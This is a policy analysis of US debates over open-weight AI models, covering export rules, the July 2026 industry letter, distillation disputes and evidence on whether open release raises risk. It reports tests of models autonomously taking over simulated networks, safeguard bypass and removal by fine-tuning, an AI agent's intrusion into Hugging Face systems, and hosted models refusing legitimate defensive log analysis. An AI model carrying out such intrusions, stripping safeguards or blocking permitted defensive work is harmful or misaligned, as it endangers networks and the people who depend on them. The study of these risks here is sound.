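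The Commerce Department's Entity List, to which officials have repeatedly considered adding Chinese AI companies, is also an export control. Americans need a licence to supply a listed company with American technology. Downloading a file the company has published does not supply it with anything, so a listing would not by itself outlaw American use of its open models, though cautious firms might stop using them.

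A ban on use is easiest to enforce when the government is the customer, because it can write the rule into its contracts. The Commerce Department can also act against foreign technology in private supply chains. In 2024 it barred Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, from selling to Americans or sending them updates, but it did not penalise people who kept the software. Unlike antivirus software, which soon loses its value without updates, an open-weight model keeps working. The Tom's Hardware article *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* describes a ban on downloadable weights as nearly impossible to enforce.

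Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes requiring models to pass tests covering cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control before they can enter the American market. The government could enforce this requirement against an American developer before release. A Chinese developer that gives its weights away and has no American customers would have little reason to comply, so the government would enforce the rule mainly through the American cloud companies that host the model.

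### From the 2024 inquiry to the AI Action Plan

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI directed the Commerce Department to study powerful models whose weights are widely available. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked the public for comments in February 2024 and received more than 300. Its 30 July 2024 report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. NTIA advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with warning signs chosen in advance, and act if the risks grew, possibly by restricting access to weights.

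The report judged open models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk that releasing the weights adds beyond what closed models and existing tools already pose. In March 2024, Mozilla and the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital-rights group, had organised a letter asking the Commerce Secretary to preserve the benefits of open models, base policy on clear evidence of marginal risk, and tailor any remedy to a well-defined risk. NTIA's conclusions fit all three requests, and the report's footnotes cite many of the public comments.

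But NTIA had already asked in its call for comments how the risks of open weights compared with those of closed ones. Academics led by Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani had published a framework for assessing marginal risk that February. Staff of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, wrote favourably about open weights three weeks before the report. The advocates probably strengthened a view that NTIA was already inclined to take.

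In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, an export rule that mostly concerned chips. It also required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule exempted open-weight models because the Commerce Department judged that the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks for the time being. It also exempted any closed model less capable than the best open one, and the EU's Code of Practice later made a similar exception to its security duties.

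Advocates' influence on this exclusion is hard to establish because the department published no earlier draft for comparison. NTIA's report was less than six months old at the time, and American export law already exempted most published technology and software. Requiring a license to publish weights would have departed further from existing policy than excluding them did. The exclusion had no practical effect because the Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule.

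The Trump administration's *America's AI Action Plan* of July 2025 moved federal policy from tolerating open models to promoting them. It let developers choose between open and closed release but said the government should create a supportive environment for open models, partly because they could become global standards and so had strategic value. It proposed easier access to computing power for start-ups and academics, and help for small businesses to adopt open models. It also told the Commerce Department to test Chinese models for censorship and agreement with the Communist Party's positions.

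Hugging Face had asked that March for support for open models and for public research computing, and the plan contains both. Many others had made similar requests among the more than 10,000 responses to the White House's call for ideas. Andreessen Horowitz, which had fought SB 1047, was well placed to influence the plan because a former partner, Sriram Krishnan, was a White House adviser on AI. The success of the Chinese company DeepSeek's open model that January also gave the administration its own reason to support open models. The plan justifies openness mainly by American leadership, which suggests that rivalry with China mattered more than the freedom to study and modify software.

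### The measures officials considered

The administration promoted open models in public while some of its officials looked for ways to keep Chinese ones out. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes four measures that they considered in 2025:

- adding several Chinese AI laboratories to the Entity List;
- a security advisory from the National Security Agency and the White House cyber office, to discourage companies from using the models;
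- an executive order letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for a breach;
- supply-chain rules aimed at Chinese open-source models.

Colleagues who worried about stifling innovation stopped all four attempts to restrict open weights. Krishnan, a leading opponent of restriction, had left by July 2026. On 16 July the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and the officials who wanted restrictions tried again.

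Within days the administration had settled on distillation as its main complaint. In distillation, a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers to large numbers of questions, which costs far less than developing the same abilities from scratch. Officials accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model this way. Michael Kratsios, the president's chief technology adviser, called legitimate distillation vital to open innovation but condemned "large-scale, covert industrial distillation", according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and Entity List designations.

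This gave the government a way to act against particular companies without restricting open weights in general. The legal basis is less clear than the word "theft" suggests. American copyright does not protect text that a machine writes by itself, so a company whose model has been distilled relies mainly on its terms of service and on fraud and trade secret law.

### The letter of 24 July

On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies published an open letter asking policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, promoted the letter. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) credits Microsoft with coordinating it.

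News reports disagree about who signed at first. The version on Nvidia's website, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists 25 signatories, without OpenAI or Google. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* gives the same number and names both as absent. The often-repeated figure of 32 comes from Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), which is timed at 17:03 on 25 July and already includes OpenAI. If that is Beijing time, OpenAI had signed by about 5 a.m. on Saturday in Washington. Google followed later that Saturday. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) listed it among the new names, 50 in all, at 11:34 on Sunday morning in China, still Saturday night in Washington. By 3 August the list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) had passed 270 and included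 Amazon, GitHub and EleutherAI.

The signatories argue that open models increase competition because start-ups, universities and public bodies can build on them without training their own or paying the highest prices for every task. They say open weights also create rivalry among cloud companies, chipmakers and application developers, and keep customers from depending on one supplier. American companies' behaviour supports this argument. Airbnb runs its customer-service agent on Alibaba's Qwen, and Anysphere built its Composer 2 coding model on a version of Kimi. But the open models that companies were choosing were largely Chinese, which is awkward for a letter about American leadership.

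The letter's signatories argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparably capable models to detect and rehearse attacks. They add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot see, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They compare open weights to open-source software, where more flaws are found because many people can read the code. The comparison is only partly apt, because a corrected program removes the danger for everyone who installs it, while releasing a corrected model does not stop an attacker from using the old one.

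The signatories ask policymakers not to confuse distillation, a common technique, with unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models, and to address those efforts through "targeted legal and commercial frameworks". Kratsios had made nearly the same distinction that week.

The signatories also concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because a developer loses control of the weights on release and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Their remedy does not address these risks well, because the protections they want, tied to "real and demonstrated harms", would come too late for a model that nobody can recall, and they propose no required test before release.

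### Anthropic's position and the replies

Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded in a company statement on 27 July that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He wrote that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition but would not stop criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate businesses.

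Amodei mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression, a danger he considers the same whether or not that government publishes the weights. He also fears that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and thinks open weights may be riskier in this respect because nobody can monitor their use or withdraw them. Anthropic therefore asks for tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

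Amodei agreed with much of the letter, including its remedy for unlawful distillation, but not with the idea that wide access "necessarily" helps defenders more than attackers. The letter is more cautious than that, saying openness "may" be an important path to safety. Amodei's example is still serious. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with materials that are easy to buy. Having the same model would not be enough for defenders to catch up, because vaccinating a population takes years.

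Critics attacked Anthropic's motives more than its proposals. David Sacks, an outside AI adviser to the White House, wrote that the leading closed laboratories wanted the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) lists him among those who accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) cites other critics who called distillation a standard practice and Anthropic a poor messenger, since it had paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. The law firm Mishcon de Reya made the same point about books and added that fear of AI in the wrong state's hands may be sound American policy but "is not a safety argument".

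The complaint about books is relevant to fairness, but it does not show that distillation is harmless or that chip controls fail. Mishcon de Reya is right about Amodei's main fear, which concerns who holds power, but the worry about biological attacks applies to a model from any country. The Next Web found a real tension in Anthropic's record. In June, Anthropic objected to the export controls on its own models because, it said, the same capability was widely available elsewhere. The letter's signatories could make the same argument about many open models. Mandatory testing partly addresses this argument, because a test could show whether a new release adds anything dangerous.

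Such a rule would burden developers of open models more, even if it set the same requirements for everyone. A hosted model that fails a test may pass once its developer adds a filter, but an open-weight developer has to change the model itself or keep it private.

### What the government has done since July

| Measure | How it treats open weights | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Defence act for 2026, section 1532 | No distinction; goes by the developer | Law since December 2025 |
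| White House framework for testing new models | Leaves open models out | In use since August 2026; voluntary |
| China FIREWALL Act | No distinction; covers software built on barred models | Introduced 1 October 2026 |
| Senate's defence bill for 2027, section 1651 | No distinction; covers derivative models | Approved in committee by mid-October |
| Commerce Department's remote-computing rule | Not about weights; limits access to chips | In force since November 2026 |
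| Public disclosure of Chinese models | Would apply to companies that use them | Under discussion in November 2026 |

The White House framework lets companies submit closed models for government review before release. The administration did not plan to publish the framework, but Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that it explicitly does not restrict open models after release. This is backwards for safety, because the review covers models that a company could still withdraw and leaves out those it could not. Even a framework that included open models would have had little influence over Chinese developers, who do not need Washington's goodwill.

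Congress has focused on what the government itself buys. Section 1532, as summarised by the Emerging Technology Observatory, gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove AI developed by DeepSeek and its parent company, High Flyer. Newer bills would go further. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) explains that the FIREWALL Act would bar federal agencies from using models by "foreign entities of concern" or buying software that relies on such models. Section 1651 would keep models linked to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Moonshot, out of the Pentagon. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that, as of 15 October, the full House had passed its defence bill, but the Senate's had passed only the Armed Services Committee.

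None of these provisions distinguishes open weights from closed ones, but the rule on derivatives would affect open models most because outsiders can freely modify a model only if they have its weights. Suppose an American company retrains Qwen to search contracts and sells the tool to a hospital, a federal agency and the Pentagon. The hospital could keep the tool under either bill. The FIREWALL Act would stop the sale to the agency, and section 1651 would stop the sale to the Pentagon unless the company had retrained the model so much that it no longer "substantially" derived from Qwen. In SB 1047, California's legislators tried to use numerical thresholds to settle how much retraining is enough.

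Section 1651 also counts distillation as derivation. An American model trained largely on a Chinese model's answers could fall under the ban even though it contains none of that model's weights. Nvidia trained some of its earlier open models partly on DeepSeek's answers, so the clause could apply to companies that the bill's supporters hope will replace the Chinese ones.

*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne on 20 November, describes a plan to require companies such as Airbnb to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. The executive branch had taken no punitive action against Chinese AI companies by then, and officials saw disclosure as a way to discourage use of the models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. Disclosure would have some safety value if companies also said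 which version they ran and where, because customers could then check for known weaknesses, whereas they would learn much less from knowing only that a model is Chinese.

The same day, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published a joint report that compared Chinese models to the Huawei and ZTE equipment that operators later had to remove from American networks at great expense. The committees found that the United States lacks an open-weight alternative at the price and performance buyers want. Their first recommendation is to build one, and their second is to find out which models American organisations run. The government has had trouble tracking the models it uses itself. Reuters had reported in September that a federal website for searching proposed regulations used an Alibaba model.

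The most forceful new measure is a chip rule that the Commerce Department issued on 16 November to stop Chinese companies from renting large amounts of advanced American computing power in other countries. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that overseas data centres serving Chinese companies must identify the end users. Tang says the rule took effect immediately, while Reuters dates it from 19 November.

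Companies have meanwhile defended themselves against distillation. In October, Anthropic reported that new limits and detection systems had cut the reasoning text that outsiders could extract from its models by 90% to 99%, but had also reduced revenue and disrupted legitimate users. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say such defences helped delay the next flagship model from Z.AI, another Chinese developer. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to foreign computing power. Although Washington has not restricted published weights, it may still reduce the number of strong open models by making them harder to train.

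### Who shaped the outcome

The letter's signatories asked that there be no general restriction on open weights, and there was none as of early December 2026. This is weak evidence of the letter's influence, because officials had already rejected four such measures in 2025, before the letter existed. Kratsios had also defended open innovation before or just as the letter appeared. The August framework's clause on open models came after the letter and is the most plausible example of its influence, but no official has publicly linked the two.

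Open-source organisations probably mattered less here than in any of the European campaigns. The Linux Foundation and Mozilla were the only long-established open-source nonprofits among the first 25 signatories of the 2026 letter, and the Open Source Initiative was not on the August list. These groups made their main contribution earlier. In 2024 they helped make marginal risk the standard for judging open weights, and they supplied the comparison with open-source software that the letter relies on.

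Chipmakers, cloud companies and businesses that use cheap models had more influence in 2026. Reuters' sources say that officials wanted to avoid angering industry. But Nvidia, which helped lead the campaign for open weights, could not prevent the November rule on remote computing, which reduces demand for its chips. The administration moved towards Anthropic's position on chips but did not adopt mandatory testing, the proposal that would have done most to address misuse of open models.

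Rivalry with China was the biggest factor. It produced the demands for a ban, but it also made American open models a national goal. Fortune (2026) points out that Xi Jinping was making much the same case for openness as Huang, which made it harder to present open weights as an American cause. Trade diplomacy then discouraged punishment for distillation. Trump was due to meet Xi for the third time that year in the week of the chip rule, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told PBS that the president might not want to upset relations over distillation. Uren had written in July that Entity List additions seemed certain. If relations break down, such additions could quickly become likely again, whatever open-source groups say.

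## Whether open release raises or lowers risk

The disputes over exemptions, licences and bans all turn on whether publishing a model's weights makes people more or less safe. Open-source advocates argue from four premises:

1. Open models add little risk to what people can already do with hosted models, search engines and ordinary software.
2. Outsiders who can examine a model find faults that its developer missed.
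3. Defenders need capable models that they can run on their own computers.
4. Leaving advanced AI to a few companies is itself dangerous.

Advocates of open release conclude that the law should punish harmful uses and not restrict publication. Most of their arguments appear in the July 2026 letter.

Opponents of open release argue that once people have downloaded a model, its developer cannot take it back, stop users from removing its safeguards, or see when it is misused. They add that open models keep getting more capable, so a policy that was safe for one generation may not be safe for the next.

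Few people dispute the facts cited by opponents of open release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) accepts all of them. Z.ai, the Chinese company that publishes the GLM models, wrote the framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI. It even advises developers to set more cautious limits before an open release than before a hosted one. The disagreement is over how much harm an open release adds, and what baseline to measure it against.

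### Marginal risk and its baselines

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines marginal risk as how much open models increase society's risk from intentional misuse, compared with closed models or older technologies such as web search. By this measure, an open model that describes a dangerous virus adds no risk if an encyclopedia describes it equally well.

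Kapoor and colleagues ask researchers who study the misuse of open models to name the threat and the attacker, and to describe the risk and the defences that would exist without those models. Researchers should then show what risk open models add, judge how easily defenders could respond, and state their assumptions. Kapoor's team checked seven misuse studies against these steps and found six incomplete. An incomplete study may still be right about the danger, but it hasn't shown that open models increase it.

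Staff of GitHub, Hugging Face, Meta, EleutherAI and the Open Source Initiative helped write the paper, and all five organizations had reasons to want the risk to look small. The paper's finding that open models add considerable risk of sexual deepfakes is more convincing because it goes against those interests.

The definition leaves out accidents. Tse and colleagues point out that ordinary fine-tuning can unintentionally weaken a model's safety training, and that a flaw in a popular open model spreads to the products people build on it.

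Even for deliberate misuse, the answer depends on the baseline. Suppose criminals in one country carry out 100 serious attacks a year with search engines and ordinary software. The number rises to 110 after hosted AI models arrive. Companies then publish four open models, and each adds 5 attacks a year, bringing the total to 130.

| Baseline for judging the fourth open model | Attacks a year at the baseline | Attacks a year after release | Difference |
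|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 130 | 30 |
| Hosted models only | 110 | 130 | 20 |
| Hosted models and three earlier open ones | 125 | 130 | 5 |
| The same, with the fourth model available only as a hosted service | 127 | 130 | 3 |

All four differences are correct, but each is the answer to a different question. A company deciding whether to publish the fourth model can prevent five attacks a year by abandoning it, or three a year by selling access instead. If a rival will publish a similar model six months later, abandoning the fourth model prevents only two or three attacks in total.

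A legislature could have prevented 20 attacks a year by acting before the first release. It cannot undo the first three releases, but in estimating a rule's benefit it should count every future release the rule would cover. If six more models would follow the fourth, and each of those seven would add 5 attacks a year, the rule would eventually prevent 35 a year.

Every developer in the example could truthfully claim that its own model had raised the number of attacks by less than 5%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, warns that such small increases add up. The EU's Code of Practice uses a moving baseline, since it drops the security duty for any model weaker than one people can already download.

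### How far open models trail closed ones

The lag between closed and open models determines how long defenders have to prepare. Several groups have estimated this lag by finding the older closed model that a new open one matches. Epoch AI collects its estimates in *Open-weight models*. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compared a range of abilities in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) and had earlier tested DeepSeek V4 Pro. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only cyber skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* An independent analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, combined results from 17 tests.

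| Source | Date | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Overall ability | About 3 months |
| CAISI | April 2026 | Overall ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Overall ability since January | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Overall ability of GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Cyber skills of GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
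| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber skills of leading open models | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber skills of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 2026 | 8 private and 9 public tests | 8 to 10 months on private tests, 4 to 6 on public ones |

The difference between private and public tests probably explains some of the disagreement. A developer can train on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, which inflates its model's score. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. But on a software test that CAISI wrote and kept private, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

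How far open models lag behind closed ones also depends on the task. AISI gave models 70 short cyber tasks, ranging from novice to expert level, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier, at every level of difficulty. In simulated attacks on whole networks, which require a long sequence of correct decisions, it only matched a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months through most of 2025, so open models seem to have caught up somewhat on cyber skills.

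Open models can become more dangerous even if their lag behind closed models stays the same, because they keep becoming more capable. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had recorded. With a lag of four to seven months, open models would reach the same level between August and November. AISI cautions that it cannot predict from its measurements whether open models will repeat a jump of that size.

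The largest open models need hardware that limits who can run them at first, which gives some protection, so Tse and colleagues expect mainly well-resourced attackers to misuse them. But Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less before. An ability that only a well-funded group can use at first may therefore be available to a hobbyist the following year.

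### What government testers found

AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, before the company published the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test on a simulated company network with about 20 machines and a 32-step path to a complete takeover. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the path. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 reached step 17, and the most capable American models reached step 28.5.

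Kimi K3 took over the whole of a simulated network in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models succeeded in six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks without further human help if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. The simulation had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result does not show that the model could take over a well-protected company's network.

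Kimi K3 did much worse on the other main test, in which models tried to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. It never gained full control of the target, whereas the leading models did so 20 times on average. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' security risks, similarly reports that Kimi K3 was much more reliable than GLM-5.2 in long attacks but solved nothing in the hardest set.

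These scores could understate the importance of a new open release. The testers switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, but a criminal with an ordinary account would face those safeguards. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten tasks that asked it to build an attack without giving a reason. CAISI also found that it answered sensitive biology questions much more often than American models, although that test did not check whether the answers were correct.

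Hosted models' safeguards are far from perfect, however. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers could bypass models' safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. A skilled attacker is therefore choosing between an open model with no effective safeguards and a stronger hosted model whose safeguards sometimes fail. The hosted model may still be more useful to the attacker, but its developer can detect the attack, close the account and fix the safeguard.

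Price also affects the comparison. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with the older Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Opus, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far in the attack.

More recent evidence is less comforting. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open model, had turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the fixes, at a cost of about $1,000 per release. Firefox's developers publish their fixes as open code, which shows a capable reader where the flaws were. Open models may therefore force open-source projects to deliver fixes faster or keep them private for longer. The experiment does not show that any attackers have used an open model this way.

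In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little cybersecurity risk from automated searches for software flaws. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that more capable models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Defenders still have better tools because the best closed models remain ahead, but the results for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 make the second assumption much less secure.

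### Recorded misuse

Records of real attacks are a poor guide to how often criminals choose open models. Companies that host models can watch for misuse and publish what they find, but nobody sees what people do with a model on their own computers. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that recorded misuse by Boko Haram, a Nigerian militant group, mostly involved closed models. The militants may have preferred those models, or investigators may have had better records of their use.

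In July 2026, an AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's systems, stole credentials and moved between internal computer clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company did not know whether the agent ran on a hosted model or an open one. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reported soon afterwards that Hugging Face was investigating the incident with OpenAI, and The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* calls it "OpenAI's breach". The attacking system therefore seems to have come from a developer best known for closed models. The case does not support a claim that serious AI-run attacks depend on open weights.

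For sexual deepfakes, the evidence against open release is strong. Kapoor and colleagues found in 2024 that people had used open image generators to make vast numbers of sexual images of real people without their consent. Photo-editing software and simpler AI tools had already made such images possible, and one bot had produced more than 100,000 of them. Open generators made the problem worse because someone could fine-tune a model to depict a particular person and share that model with people who had no technical skill. Many also ran on an ordinary phone or laptop. The cheap fake-nude services that California legislators heard about are a more recent example.

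A ban on new open image generators might not help much now, because the old ones still work and are good enough for the people who misuse them. Open generators as a group have a high marginal risk, but another similar one may add very little. Kapoor and colleagues thought it more practical to act against models tailored to this misuse and against the images they produce. A new generator could still be more harmful than the old ones if it made better images, produced video or was easier to use.

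Biological misuse, by contrast, has caused little recorded harm but could do much greater damage. A think-tank summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Fattahi (2026) gives the report's figures for specialised tools, such as models that design proteins. Of the best-performing tools, 23% had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. Only 3% of 375 tools had any safeguards. These figures do not show that a person without a laboratory and years of training could use one of the tools to make a weapon.

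### What outsiders can check

Publishing weights makes some checks easier. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, so it did not need Z.ai's permission or rely on Z.ai's systems. When CAISI and AISI tested Kimi K3 before its weights were public, they could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. CAISI's estimate of the model's cyber ability therefore came from a single test, which made it less certain.

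Chat access is not enough for some safety research. Researchers who study how a model represents an idea internally need its weights, and AISI says some of its own work on model transparency depends on them. Open weights also let other scientists repeat an experiment on the same model years later, whereas companies regularly retire hosted models.

Closed developers can choose to offer much of the same access. American companies let CAISI test versions of their models with the outer safeguards turned off, which ordinary customers cannot do. With open weights, critics can examine a model without the developer's cooperation, even if the developer would prefer to keep them out. But Kapoor and colleagues warn that weights alone reveal little about a model's training data or whom the model has harmed.

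Attackers can keep using the old version of an open model after a fault is fixed. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that even honest users have to choose to install a correction. Outside scrutiny therefore improves safety most for honest users and for the developer's next model.

### Defenders who need their own models

Hugging Face's response to the July attack is the best recent evidence that defenders need open models. Its staff first asked hosted models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacking agent, but the models' guardrails blocked the work because the log was full of real attack commands. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own computers. It reconstructed the attack in hours instead of the days such work usually takes, without sending any stolen credentials outside its systems.

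Hugging Face makes its money from open models, so it had an interest in telling this story. But its account is detailed and plausible, and the company said the incident was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

Providers of hosted models could verify security teams in advance and relax the guardrails for them, which would have solved the problem of blocked requests. But verification would not have kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company. A hospital, bank or government department with secrets to protect may therefore need a local model even if every hosted provider has verified its security team.

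The case does not show that defenders need open models with the latest capabilities. GLM-5.2 was already about four months behind on cyber skills when Hugging Face used it, but it was good enough to read a log. Closed models also do useful defensive work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how Big Sleep, a Google system that searches for software flaws, reportedly stopped criminals from exploiting one in 2025.

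Advocates of open release argue that open models help defenders more than attackers. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told The Next Web that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, called this overstated, saying that a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can.

Whether open release raises or lowers risk depends partly on how quickly defenders can respond. A large technology company can use an AI model to find a flaw, fix it and protect every customer the same day. A hospital with old equipment may wait months for a supplier's update, and the same model could help an attacker find the flaw in the meantime. Defenders are slower still in biology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage there and that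 AI could increase it. The case for giving defenders open models is therefore good in parts of cybersecurity but poor for biological weapons.

### Dependence on a few companies

If all AI were hosted, its users would depend on the decisions of a few firms and the governments that regulate them. Anthropic's customers experienced this when export controls led the company to switch off two models. AISI lists among the benefits of open weights a dependable base that no provider can alter or withdraw. Kapoor and colleagues add that closed developers alone decide what their models may say, while people can change an open model to suit their own values.

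Open weights reduce this dependence but don't end it. Kapoor and colleagues expect them to increase competition among companies that build on models but to do little about the small number of firms that make advanced chips. They also hope that varied derivatives will be less likely to fail together. But Tse and colleagues describe the danger that thousands of products share one popular open model and inherit the same hidden weakness. Which effect is larger depends on how much people change the model, which neither work measures.

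The danger of concentrated control over AI probably grows with capability. If AI systems come to do much of a country's research and administration, whoever controls the only good ones will have great power over everyone else. This is a serious argument for open release. But the damage one person could do with an open model also grows with capability, so the danger of concentration does not by itself favour publishing the most powerful systems. Open models a year behind the best would already give customers an alternative to the leading companies, though they would offer less protection against a company or government that used its lead aggressively.

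### Protection inside the weights

Publishing weights would be much less dangerous if developers could build in safeguards that users cannot remove. Users can remove most current safeguards, because developers add them by training a finished model to refuse certain requests, which leaves the underlying knowledge in place.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead tried removing information about biological threats from the text before training. The researchers came from EleutherAI, which had campaigned for open-source exemptions in Europe, and from AISI. They trained several language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on unfiltered text. For others, software searched the training documents for technical terms related to biological threats. The strictest version discarded every document with enough of these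 terms, about 8% of the total in the main phase of training. A milder version passed flagged documents to a second program in the final phase, which restored those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

The team measured dangerous knowledge with harmless multiple-choice questions on topics related to biological weapons. Models could often guess the answers, and always choosing the longest option scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The team therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone, which left 868. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on the remaining questions but about as well on general knowledge.

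The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the best earlier safeguards could withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly weakened the other safeguards but made no difference to the filtered models. This matters for companies that want to customise a model without making it dangerous.

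O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone gave it the relevant document. A different safeguard helped against this, but no combination of safeguards they tried withstood an attack that used both documents and fine-tuning. They also acknowledge that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is not very much. They think an attacker's main obstacle would be collecting good material, since their own dataset and tests cost over $200,000 to make.

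Filtering training data seems to work for precise knowledge that appears in few documents, but much less well for general behaviour. Models trained without abusive text did not reliably resist attempts to make them abusive. The experiment also used small models, far less capable than GLM-5.3, and a larger model might work out some of what the filter removed from its knowledge of ordinary biology.

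Later research has both extended the result and weakened it. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) actively suppressed medical knowledge while training a model with a billion weights. Relearning that knowledge took more than 20 times as much text as it did after filtering alone. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found that leaving viral proteins out of the training data made all but the smallest models worse at viral tasks without affecting other tasks. However, in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) retested the models from *Deep Ignorance* and found that their apparent resistance could be removed with little effort.

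No existing method justifies publishing a model that would be dangerous without its safeguards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identifies a model's use of outside documents as a problem that no lasting safeguard yet addresses. Filtering training data also has a drawback, because a model that knows little about viruses is less useful to people who develop vaccines. It may still be worth doing as one layer of protection, since it is cheap and makes misuse harder for people with little skill or money.

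### What would change the answer

| Advocates' premise | How it holds for today's open models | Evidence that would change this |
|---|---|---|
| Open models add little risk | Plausible for most everyday uses; false for sexual deepfakes; increasingly doubtful for cyberattacks; unproven for biological weapons | A controlled trial in which people with an open model complete dangerous tasks that people with search engines and hosted models cannot |
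| Outsiders find faults | True, though weights reveal little about training data | Closed developers giving independent critics equal access |
| Defenders need models they can run | True for urgent work with secret data | Hosted services that reliably recognise defenders and keep their data private |
| Concentration is dangerous | True, and likely to matter more as AI improves | Strong competition among closed developers that no single government can switch off |

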